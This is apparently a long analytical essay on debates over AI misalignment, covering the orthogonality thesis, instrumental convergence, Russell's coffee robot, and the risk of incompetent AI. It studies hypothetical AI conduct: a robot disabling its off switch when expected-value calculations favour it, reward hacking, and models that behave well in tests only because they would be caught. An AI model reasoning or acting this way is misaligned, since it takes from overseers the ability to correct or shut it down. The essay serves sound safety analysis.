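Mitchell's argument in her 2019 op-ed doesn't depend on a rule. She begins by noting that Asimov's robots misconstrue their laws, a precedent that counts against Marcus, and then gives an example from Russell. A superintelligent climate-control system, told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, decides that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero.

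Mitchell objects to the kind of mind this example assumes. Russell, Bostrom and the others she calls the "superintelligentsia" imagine a machine with the generality of a human mind and the speed, precision and programmability of a computer. It would read every book, never need sleep and have no emotions or irrational biases. It would surpass people in general wisdom and social skills but lack the common sense to see that killing everyone is wrong.

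She answers that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, and that emotions, desires and a sense of selfhood and autonomy can't easily be separated from the rest of it. If people ever build a generally intelligent machine, she argues, its objectives will develop along with its other qualities because it will be embedded in human society and culture. Common sense, values and social judgment will temper how it pursues those objectives, because general intelligence requires all three. She suspects that even the supposed defects of human thought, including biases, help make people generally intelligent.

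To show how misleading intuitions about machine intelligence can be, Mitchell borrows a question from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*: will a thinking computer be able to add fast? Hofstadter's answer was "perhaps not". The brain's hardware does complex calculations, but people can't use their neurons directly to add up a grocery bill, because the thinking self has no access to that level. Hofstadter considers this lucky, since access would leave us "addle-brained". In the same way, a thinking computer would contain fast arithmetic circuits that its conscious level could not use. Mitchell takes this as a reason to doubt that a machine could combine general intelligence with all its mechanical powers, though she acknowledges that she "can't prove" the larger claim.

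Hofstadter's point is a good one about minds, but it does little to support the conclusion. A person with a pocket calculator can add quickly without thinking any less clearly, and a language model can write a short program to do its sums. The example is also about speed, and a machine that was slow at arithmetic could still have the wrong goals. Mitchell's only real evidence for the claim about goals is that human beings develop values as they grow up among other people. This is true, but some of the people who organized famines and massacres were intelligent and socially skilled, and they had grown up among other people too. The human case is much better evidence that general intelligence comes with values than that it comes with good values.

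Mitchell also disagrees with Marcus and Davis, whose argument depends on a machine accepting the rules engineers give it. She writes that people will not easily "insert" or "align" a machine's objectives. If she is right, engineers could not correct a machine whose upbringing had gone wrong just by giving it a list of admirable people.

### Two arguments for the integration version

The philosopher Steve Petersen had already tried to supply something closer to a proof in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He played devil's advocate against Bostrom, using principles that Bostrom accepts, and began with Bostrom's example of a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips. It is unclear whether staples count as paperclips, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips in a computer simulation, or clips that nobody can ever use because all the paper and all the people have become paperclips.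 He argues that nobody could program all the answers in advance, so even this machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

Petersen argues that a machine could learn its final goal by looking for the set of beliefs and goals that fit together best, with all of them open to revision. The difficulty is that learning requires a standard to correct against. If the machine has a standard for correcting its final goal, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along, and if it has none, the change is arbitrary. Petersen's standard is coherence, which he thinks is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

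He sees something similar in a method that Bostrom discusses, in which a machine weighs every goal it might turn out to have:

value of an outcome = Σ (probability that goal *i* is the right one, given that outcome) × (score of the outcome under goal *i*)

This leaves open how to scale the scores under different possible goals, and that choice can decide whether anyone survives. Suppose an ordinary factory would make a million usable clips, while converting the Earth would make a trillion clips that nobody could use. The machine assigns 99% probability to the goal of making usable clips and 1% to the goal of making any clips at all. If it weights the number of clips by these probabilities, the factory scores a million and conversion scores ten billion, so it converts the Earth. If it first rescales each goal so that the better plan scores 1, the factory scores about 0.99 and conversion scores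 0.01, so it builds the factory. The evidence about what people meant is the same in both cases. Petersen acknowledges that the method isn't ready for use and that nobody knows how to specify its criterion in detail.

Petersen next argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. He draws on the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who cares nothing for pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and will want to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Software can copy and modify itself, which blurs the line between a future self and a descendant, so he argues that a coherent machine will treat its descendants as carrying on its own project. It will also notice that it is carrying on the project of its predecessors, including its human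 designers. It can work out why they wanted paperclips, and it will make useful ones. If the designer was a mad scientist, she too was continuing projects that others began, so the machine eventually has to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

 

Petersen himself added the step backward to the designers, and it is easy to doubt. Wanting its present goals achieved gives an agent a reason to protect them in the future, but no reason to adopt the goals of whatever produced it. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet people who understand this use contraception. Petersen also allows an exception for goals simple enough to need no learning. If somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, and that were enough to drive a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". He put the chance that superintelligences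 will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), written after language models had entered the debate, starts from living things. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its reaction combines a prediction that the berry may be poisonous with a judgment that poison is bad. Knowledge and values evolved together because both helped animals survive. Values also direct an animal's attention, and Heylighen argues that no intelligence could manage without such a filter.

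Heylighen argues that a machine that judged every possibility by its contribution to one goal would never finish. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰ possible courses, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. The difficulty of knowing what is relevant without examining everything is called the frame problem. Language models get around it by going straight to plausible continuations, and they learned what is plausible from human writing, which is full of human values. Asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, a model might investigate new molecular techniques, but Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero.

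The arithmetic shows that an intelligent system needs a filter, but not that the filter has to contain human values. Go has far more possible games than chess, and Marcus points out that machines now play it better than the best human. They don't examine every sequence of moves, because they have learned which moves deserve attention, and their only aim is to win. Marcus uses Go to make a different point, that machines have become superb at taking territory on a board while their desire for actual territory has stayed at zero. That is reassuring about ambition, but it also shows skill growing enormously with no change in the aim, which the integration version would not lead us to expect. Heylighen would answer that a machine that pursues only one goal can succeed only in a small niche like Go.

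Heylighen's account of language models is strongest for a system that only predicts text. Even then, he thinks the text is very unlikely to include plans for murder or theft, although these are common in crime novels. Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever earns a high score, and Heylighen acknowledges that this can produce reward hacking. Such training can make a continuation likely because it scores well, even if it would be very implausible in human writing.

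Heylighen and Mitchell also disagree about what accompanies intelligence. Mitchell expects general intelligence to involve emotions, desires and a sense of self. Heylighen finds remarkable intelligence in models that, he argues, have no feelings and no goals of their own. Both expect values to accompany intelligence, but if Heylighen is right, these models are already intelligent without much of what Mitchell thought inseparable from intelligence.

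He ends by warning that if people selected AI agents for their ability to grow and reproduce independently, the agents could evolve values that conflict with human ones, and might compete with people for electricity. This worry is sensible, and it limits his argument considerably. Such agents would be intelligent, and their values would have developed together with their intelligence, as the integration version says. But those values would still be bad for people, because the selection process rewarded the wrong thing.

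### Why this is not a doubt about timelines

All of these arguments assume that the capable machine exists. Marcus separates doubts about capability from doubts about misalignment in a single answer. He first says that machines able to do such things are "a long way away, if ever", and then that the story "also" assumes they would be too dumb to understand anything else. The second point does not depend on the first. Brooks likewise discusses the arrival of general AI under one heading and misaligned values under another.

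MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, criticized an earlier essay by Brooks for conflating how severe a risk is with how soon it will come. Brooks had told his readers to relax because even with spectacular luck, AI would have only "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years. Progress in AI could prove that forecast wrong without refuting the claim that a program able to subvert society would understand the people it was hurting.

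The brittleness of AI in 2019 does not support the common-sense argument, because a network that mistakes a blurred background for an animal lacks the understanding that is supposed to keep people safe. A skeptic can consistently hold that machines are too weak to do harm now and will later be wise enough to avoid it, but needs a further reason to rule out a dangerous period in between, when machines may be powerful in some ways and still have poor judgment.

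If the argument works, it lowers the risk however soon capable AI arrives, which doubts about timing cannot do. If capable AI were certain to arrive, Carlsmith's remaining estimates would imply a 7.9% risk of existential catastrophe by 2070. If Marcus and Davis persuaded someone to cut Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the difficulty of building safe systems to 4%, that risk would fall to 0.8%. Petersen's 30% chance of automatic ethics would lower it only to about 5.5%, and only if Carlsmith had not already allowed for it. The larger reduction requires confidence that a machine that understands what people want will also act on it.

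## The view that capability and goals are separate questions

People who worry about misalignment mostly accept that a very capable machine would understand what people want, but they deny that it would therefore do it. They think a machine's intelligence determines how well it pursues its goals, while its programming or training determines what those goals are. Writers on alignment often compare such a machine to a genie that knows exactly what a wish meant and doesn't care. If they are right, the common-sense argument fails at its last step, from understanding what people want to doing it, however much common sense the machine has.

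### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012) named this view the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

Given that definition, the thesis is fairly easy to accept. A chess program chooses moves by searching for positions with a high score. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the same program will search just as skillfully for ways to lose. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Otherwise, he thinks almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any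 goal, so a superintelligence might only want to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An intelligent alien might care about food, injury or its offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

The idea goes back at least to the 18th-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason alone can never move anyone to act. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts with somebody to find out how much he must pay to settle a debt. If he didn't care about settling it, the total would have no effect on him. On this view, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger.

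Hume did think a desire could be unreasonable in two ways. It can rest on a false belief, or it can lead someone to choose means that won't work. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. The case of false belief helps explain why the common-sense argument is attractive. If a machine's final goal were to do what people want, and it made too many paperclips because it had misunderstood them, a better understanding would stop it. But if its final goal were to make paperclips, that goal would not rest on a misunderstanding that common sense could correct.

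Philosophers still disagree about Hume's claim, and Bostrom avoids relying on it. Even if some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, motivate anyone who holds them, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs, or be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who, like Hortense, is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning is what would make a machine powerful. This is a problem for Petersen, whose argument for automatic ethics depends on a kind of coherence that a powerful planner might lack.

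### Knowing about a problem without minding it

Russell applies the thesis in his answer to Brooks. Brooks had said that any program smart enough to subvert society for goals that people had set would also understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replied that this kind of trouble is inevitable, given the way Brooks set up the case.

Brooks supposes that the machine's best plan for achieving its goals would cause problems for people. Those problems must involve something that people value and the goals leave out, because otherwise the harm would have counted against the plan. The machine may predict the harm accurately, but nothing in its goals makes that harm a reason to choose another plan.

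Suppose a city gives a machine the single goal of shortening the average commute. One plan retimes the traffic lights and saves 10 minutes without hurting anyone. Another saves 11 minutes by closing a road that ambulances use, and the machine correctly predicts that this will kill 40 people a year. It scores the plans at 10 and 11, so it closes the road. A deeper understanding of people might make its forecast more accurate, but its goal would still give those deaths no weight.

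Russell's own example is a self-driving car that accepts any address as its destination. Making the car a better driver won't cause it to refuse addresses whose street numbers are divisible by 17.

This is a good answer to the claim that understanding prevents harm, but it doesn't show that people will leave anything important out of the goals they give an AI. Russell expects them to for a separate reason, which is that people can't specify what they want completely and correctly. Someone who thinks engineers will specify goals reasonably well can accept everything he says about Brooks and still not be very worried.

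### Teaching ethics to a machine

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* makes a similar reply to Davis, who argued that a machine capable of manipulating people would need to understand their morality. An AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. Good con artists, for example, use what they know about trust and decency to take people's money.

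Davis also compared ethics with vision, a problem he expected the builders of a general intelligence to have solved. MIRI answers that they could build one without solving every problem in AI first. A blind machine that was good enough at AI research could work out vision for its builders.

Handing over ethics in the same way would be riskier, because it is much harder to tell whether an algorithm is making progress. People usually agree about whether a program has recognized a chair, but they disagree about both moral theories and particular cases. There may also be less incentive to fix ethical errors. Everyone has a reason to fix a robot that drops things because it misjudges distances, but a robot that misjudges what is fair may be just as powerful, so neither it nor a careless owner has the same incentive to correct the error.

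MIRI's other objection concerns when engineers would give the machine Davis's list of admirable dead people. MIRI uses Gandhi as the example. If engineers do this before the machine understands much, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves and may well get the definitions wrong. If they wait until the machine can work out what Gandhi would have wanted, they need some reason to trust its answers, and they must already have given it simpler safeguards.

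Instructing an early machine to adopt good values once it is capable enough to identify them doesn't help, because someone would have to explain "good values" in terms the machine could already use, and nobody knows how to do that. A later machine could explain them well, but it won't exist when engineers write the first version.

MIRI found the idea of using the dead interesting, and noted that Bostrom also wanted to fix the source of a machine's values at a particular time. But it worried about getting started. This problem is most serious if machines come to understand people only after becoming dangerous, which was natural to expect in 2015.

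### The coffee robot

Bostrom expects conflict even from a machine with a harmless goal, because of instrumental convergence. He argues that some things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One is survival, since even an agent that doesn't value its own existence has a reason to be around later if it has work to do then. Another is keeping the same goals, because an agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer of them.

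Russell gave an example in the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. Somebody nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. Russell pointed out that the best policy is to press the button, even if the chance of a shutdown is tiny. The robot needs no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power to do this. He called this "a simple mathematical observation".

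Russell gave no figures, but invented ones make the observation easy to check. Say the robot gains 1 for delivering the coffee, there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off first, and disabling the switch costs it *c*:

value of leaving the switch alone = 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

value of disabling it = 1 − *c*

Disabling the switch is worthwhile whenever *c* is less than 0.01. In Russell's version *c* is zero, so any chance of a shutdown makes disabling the switch worthwhile.

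Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who had co-written an article with LeCun dismissing fears of an AI takeover, objected that pressing the button would have drawbacks for the robot. Unless the robot were omnipotent, people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. This is a real drawback, and its size depends on how capable the robot is. Suppose that disabling the switch takes effort worth 0.001, and that if people catch the robot trying, they stop it and the coffee never arrives.

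| Chance that people stop the robot | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of trying to disable it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.990 | 0.499 |
| 5% | 0.990 | 0.949 |
| 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.998 |

All three robots have the same objective, but only the last one disables the switch. The clumsy robot in the first row and the fairly competent one below it leave the switch alone. A robot's capability affects whether misbehaving helps it achieve its objective, so a weak robot can behave well for years without anyone learning whether that objective is safe.

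Changing the objective can change what even the most capable robot does. If it also lost 0.05 for disabling the switch, its best score from trying would fall to 0.948, and it would leave the switch alone. LeCun thought designers would obviously include such safeguards. But a penalty only covers what its designers thought of. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a wish-granting device that treats any press of a regret button as a terrible outcome. Just as the user starts to reach for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them, so the button is never pressed and the device avoids the penalty.

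Zador also argued that an omnipotent robot would not need to hurt anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638, which is a solution but hardly a natural one. The comparison is a fair criticism of the story as a forecast, but it doesn't refute the calculation.

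A longer task also gives the robot more reason to avoid being shut down. LeCun observed that once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no reason to stay on. But if it has 1,000 coffees to deliver and the same 1% chance of a permanent shutdown at the start, it expects to lose 10 deliveries, and it will go to considerable trouble to avoid that. Retaliation still deters it just as well as before, because it now has 1,000 deliveries to lose.

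An article in Skeptic argues that open-ended goals give a machine reasons to acquire as many resources as possible. This puts it in conflict with others, unless the parties care about each other's welfare or are so evenly matched that trade benefits them more than force. Zador's robot is evenly matched with others in this way, but might not be if it became more capable.

### Two meanings of intelligence

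Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on one reading and deny that this reading supports the conclusion people draw from it. They reconstruct the argument for existential risk as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise is about general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, but much more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. An argument that switches meanings is invalid, like the argument that banks lend money, rivers have banks, and so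 rivers lend money.

They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them for ethical reasons. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing, and a machine that far exceeds people in general intelligence should be able to wonder too.

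If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the problem is with the first premise. Chess programs are far better than people at finding ways to win, but they aren't dangerous, because they only process what happens on the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to realize that it needs electricity, or that it could win by weakening its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

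Müller and Cannon object that a machine able to widen the frame that far should be able to widen it further. They imagine an enormously improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. In the standard story, it can think that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But it apparently can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They find no principled basis for allowing the first kind of thought and ruling out the second.

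This is a more careful version of the hope that values come with intelligence, and it identifies reflection as the way this might happen. Häggström, a mathematician who has written widely on AI risk, responds in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but he doubts that reflection would often change it.

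Suppose a paperclip maximizer evaluates whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it has not changed its goal yet, it still judges "better" by the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has.

Häggström does describe a case in which the machine would change its goal. A much more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine complies, the AI promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as large as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The machine accepts because this is the way to get the most paperclips. It has reflected on its goal and changed it using only instrumental reasoning.

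He also thinks Müller and Cannon's list of forbidden thoughts confuses being able to consider a proposition with accepting it. The Go machine can consider the proposition that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. Whether it accepts the proposition depends on what "utility" means. If the word means games won, the proposition is false, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe false things. If it means something like pleasure minus suffering, the machine can agree that killing everyone would reduce utility and still do it, because its only goal is to win at Go.

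Häggström accepts that his argument would fail if there were an objective moral truth, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and if discovering it compelled the agent to obey it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is skeptical of it. He also admits that his defense is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what the Tall Order denies.

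Even if the Tall Order were true, people might not be safe. Objective morality might require a machine to turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure, and human bodies are presumably far from the best design for that. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. If morality does favor keeping people alive, a one-in-five chance that the Tall Order is true would lower the risk by a fifth.

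Häggström has the stronger argument about validity. The argument for risk requires a machine that can reason about anything useful to its goal, and such a machine can think about ethics without being motivated by it. But he should be more doubtful that a machine would have one clear final goal. People don't seem to have one. Häggström suggests that human flexibility may be a symptom of confusion about what we want, and gives a heroin addict who robs his mother as one of the closest human approximations to a maximizer's dedication. Yet people are the best example we have of general intelligence, and machines might turn out to be confused in the same way.

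A confused machine would not necessarily be safe. Häggström, crediting a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, describes a machine's goals as moving through a space of possible goals and perhaps settling at one of several resting points. If reflection works this way, the outcome depends on the machine's starting goals, and designers would still have to choose ones near a good resting point. Müller and Cannon still think a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage. They end by saying that they may be wrong about the argument and that the risk is worth investigating.

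### Possible goals and likely ones

A more damaging objection to how people use the orthogonality thesis is that it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely any of them is. Bostrom says in a footnote to the 2012 paper that the thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

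*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that people often defend this modest claim and then rely on a much stronger one, that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated. The stronger claim makes human survival look very unlikely, because if a machine's goals were a random draw from everything a mind could want, hardly any draw would be compatible with it. In one small poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 respondents chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one, though the post acknowledges that they may have meant only that neither logically implies the other. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility.

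Russell's self-driving car illustrates the problem with the stronger claim. The car can go to any address, but most journeys end at a home, a workplace or a shop, because passengers choose the destination. Similarly, AI developers choose what to train their systems for, and nearly all of them want to avoid destroying the world. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* gives other reasons why capable machines might tend to have tolerable goals. Companies might build limited services instead of general planners. It might also be hard to model social behavior accurately without acquiring a real sense of social responsibility. Nobody knows whether these suggestions are right, but a proof that a mind could have the goal of counting sand does not rule them out.

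Alex Turner, who has worked on the mathematics of power-seeking, makes much the same criticism of the coffee debate in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He thinks the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power would be a system's best policy, or that the system would learn to seek it, given their beliefs about its likely objectives. Instead, Russell defended a calculation that was correct for the robot he had described, and LeCun and Zador denied that anyone would build that robot.

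The thesis is a strong reply to skeptics who say that a capable machine must have good goals. Examples are Brooks's claim that no such program could exist and Pinker's dismissal of a machine both brilliant and imbecilic. But the thesis does little to answer someone who says that a capable machine will probably have good goals because people will take care to build it that way. Carlsmith's 40% probability that safe systems will be difficult to build therefore needs other support, such as evidence about what training produces.

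### From a written objective to a trained model

Most of these arguments depend on the assumption that somebody writes down an objective and the machine pursues it. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a 2019 response to the debate, objects that Russell's example mixes up two different robots. One is a simple machine built to carry coffee, which treats the person and the button only as parts of a small puzzle. The other is a general assistant that has to work out what the instruction "fetch the coffee" means.

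The general assistant, when asked for coffee, must answer many questions that nobody has programmed into it, such as whose coffee to bring, how much, whether it may freeze the coffee to avoid spills, and whether a downloaded picture of a cup would do. A useful assistant answers them correctly by inferring what the speaker wants. It would be odd if it then inferred that killing somebody on the way was fine. This is a better defense of LeCun than he gave himself, because it suggests that some safeguards might come with the ability to follow instructions.

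One commenter replied that such an assistant's real objective is something like satisfying requests, rather than coffee, and that it might do that best by breeding creatures whose requests are very easy to satisfy. That answer is sound if the assistant is trying to maximize satisfied requests, but it leaves open whether a trained assistant would have a higher objective of that form.

Developers train a language model on human text and then reward some kinds of answers over others, without writing a final goal into it. The trained system doesn't necessarily want the reward, though Russell is right that reinforcement learning algorithms will accept any reward signal. Turner says it is a mistake to treat reward as specifying a goal, and that in many cases it works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the network. If a model gets a reward for a polite answer, training strengthens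 whatever produced that answer, which might be concern for the user, a habit of politeness or an interest in high scores.

This removes the simplest route from a badly written objective to a machine that single-mindedly pursues it, but it also means that a well-written objective may not produce a machine that shares it. The risk then looks more like goal misgeneralization than misspecification.

Training on human text also weakens MIRI's worry about getting started. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that current systems have to grasp concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty at a very early stage. Engineers no longer have to define "Gandhi" in code, and they can use a model's understanding while the model is still weak enough to correct. Some already have a model judge its own answers against written principles, and train it on those judgments. But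 the same essay notes that a system can know what these concepts mean without being motivated by them. Davis therefore gets the early understanding he needed, but he still has to show that it will guide what the machine does.

MIRI's point about feedback has held up better. Weak feedback probably also explains the poor judgment that METR found in recent models, and ethics is a hard case of the same problem. A model can learn from books what people say about honesty, but developers can only reward answers that look honest to whoever is judging.

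How far the coffee robot's calculation applies to a trained model depends on how the model chooses its actions. If it compares plans by how much they contribute to some outcome, it has the same reason as the robot to keep people away from the switch, even though nobody wrote the outcome down. If it mostly acts from habits and dispositions shaped by training, it may never make that comparison, or it may predict that a shutdown would interrupt its work but have no tendency to resist it. Long, open-ended tasks probably favor the first kind of system, because planning for results helps with them. A single system could also choose actions in both ways.

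Anyone can read the objective of Russell's robot and see that it gives no weight to the person by the switch, but a trained model has no written objective to check. One model might leave the switch alone because it accepts that people should be able to turn it off, and another because it would probably get caught interfering with it. While both are weak, they could behave the same way in every test.

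## The view that incompetent AI is the more serious danger

A system too weak to get away with misbehaving can still do a lot of damage if people put it in charge of something important. Several skeptics thought this was the main danger of AI. Near the end of her 2019 book, Mitchell quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who is "far more afraid of machine stupidity than of machine intelligence". *Aaron reviewed Artificial Intelligence by Melanie Mitchell* highlights this passage. In the fuller version on Goodreads, Mullainathan explains that a machine can make many good decisions and then fail spectacularly on a rare event that was not in its training data. He calls this a tail risk, after the thin ends of a probability curve, where rare events lie.

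Suppose a bank's program learned to approve mortgages during 15 years of rising house prices. Only 1,000 of the 100,000 loans it approves go bad, so the bank lets it work unsupervised. Then prices fall, and 20,000 borrowers default in a year. The bank could not have predicted this from the program's record, because every loan in it came from a time of rising prices.

Mitchell also quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thinks the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world", not that they will become too smart and take over. Marcus made a similar point about people in the White House, saying that their power matters more than their intelligence. He thought it risky and probably foolish to let a "glorified calculator" decide who gets a job or goes to jail. He noted that Amazon had spent about four years trying to automate job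 interviews before giving up.

This view adds that people can give power to a machine that isn't clever, whereas the machines in Bostrom's stories gain power by being clever. For example, a mediocre program affects many people's lives if a large company uses it to screen every job applicant.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had already predicted "a mass incompetence, as opposed to Skynet", the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. He was thinking of software that recommends books, films and romantic partners. People tend to accept its suggestions because they have nothing to compare them with. The software then learns from choices its suggestions influenced, so nobody can tell whether it is measuring people's tastes or manipulating them. Russell's complaint about social media is similar, but he blamed a badly chosen objective, whereas Lanier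 blamed people for crediting the software with intelligence it lacked.

Making machines smarter would not necessarily solve the problem. *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2015) observed that algorithms were becoming harder to understand as they became smarter. A programmer can understand each step without understanding what billions of steps produce together.

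### Remedies from engineering

In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis devote a chapter to making AI trustworthy, and much of their advice comes from ordinary engineering. An excerpt in The Economist's *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust* recommends safety margins. Engineers who expect an elevator to carry at most half a ton make sure it can carry five tons. If a driverless car seems to need a pedestrian detector that is right 99.9999% of the time, its designers should aim for 99.99999%. In a city where such cars pass 10 million pedestrians a day, the extra digit would cut missed pedestrians from ten a day to one.

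Showing that a detector is that good is hard. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it meets the higher standard would take 30 million flawless trials. The trials would also have to represent the conditions the car will meet. Marcus and Davis complain that machine-learning researchers can't offer such guarantees. They compare this to a manufacturer saying that an engine works 95% of the time without saying at what temperatures.

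They also recommend redundancy, which means having backups in case something fails. A bicycle has two brakes, and the space shuttle had five identical computers, any one of which was enough to operate it. Marcus and Davis think driverless cars should carry lidar, which measures distance with lasers, as well as cameras. How much this helps depends on how often both fail together:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses | camera misses)

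Suppose a self-driving car's camera and lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if half of the camera's misses happen in snow so heavy that the lidar fails too, both will miss about one pedestrian in 2,000, so adding the second sensor only about halves the risk.

Marcus and Davis argue that systems should have fail-safes to prevent complete disaster when everything else goes wrong. They also recommend that safety-critical systems rely on older, well-tested techniques and that designers make systems easy to maintain. They want laws and industry standards to require good practice, which they thought was mostly missing from AI in 2019.

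Some safeguards against incompetent AI would also protect people from a system with the wrong goal. A switch that cuts the power stops a confused robot and a misaligned one equally well, as long as neither can get around it. But a capable system might search for weaknesses in its safeguards, whereas a snowstorm that disables two sensors at once does so by chance. Backup copies of a model would also help less, because they would probably share its wrong goal.

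Marcus and Davis have two further remedies that make little sense unless misalignment is a real problem. One is to build in values. Marcus told The Economist that a domestic robot like Rosie, the housekeeper in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, would have to recognize the value of human life before leaving the factory. He didn't want to leave its values to chance or to the contents of its training data. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, he and Davis said that an AI must know not to enrich its owner through online theft or drug dealing. A machine that could rob a bank over the internet would be competent. The failure would be misspecification, because its owner would have asked for money without telling it to obey the law.

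Marcus and Davis's other remedy is caution about machines that alter themselves. In the excerpt in The Economist, they warn AI scientists to stay far away from systems that could "spiral out of control". They want close supervision of any research on robots that design and build other robots, because a self-reproducing population, like an invasive species, grows exponentially if nothing stops it. They think robots that improve themselves in unknown ways would expose people to unknown danger. They saw few risks in the AI of 2019, but little reason to assume that people could deal with whatever they might invent.

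Marcus and Davis accept that a machine could have the wrong values and that people could lose control of one. They disagree with Bostrom and Russell mainly about how likely these outcomes are and how hard they would be to prevent.

### A different priority

Someone can fear machine stupidity more than machine intelligence and still think both are serious dangers. Marcus and Davis told InfoQ that their largest concern, ahead of machine stupidity, was that AI's potential benefits would go unrealized, partly because its dangers and failures would put people off and partly because researchers would neglect better approaches.

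Ranking the two dangers requires an estimate of both. Suppose incompetent AI will kill 10,000 people a year for the next 50 years, or half a million in all. A misaligned system that killed all 8 billion people would kill 16,000 times as many, so the expected number of deaths would be equal if the chance of that were one in 16,000. Carlsmith's 5% is 800 times higher. Someone who accepted his figure could still work on incompetent AI, perhaps because they knew how to prevent those deaths but not how to make the larger disaster less likely. That would be a judgment about where effort does the most good, and it would not be a reason to lower the 5% estimate.

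The fear of incompetent AI is also hard to reconcile with Marcus's case against the paperclip scenario, which assumes that a dangerous machine would have common sense. If a program without common sense can do serious harm because people gave it power, then a machine doesn't need common sense to be dangerous. Marcus can hold both views only if the harm from foolish machines is much smaller than the disasters Bostrom describes. That may be true of hiring software, but it is less clear for a system in charge of weapons or a power grid.

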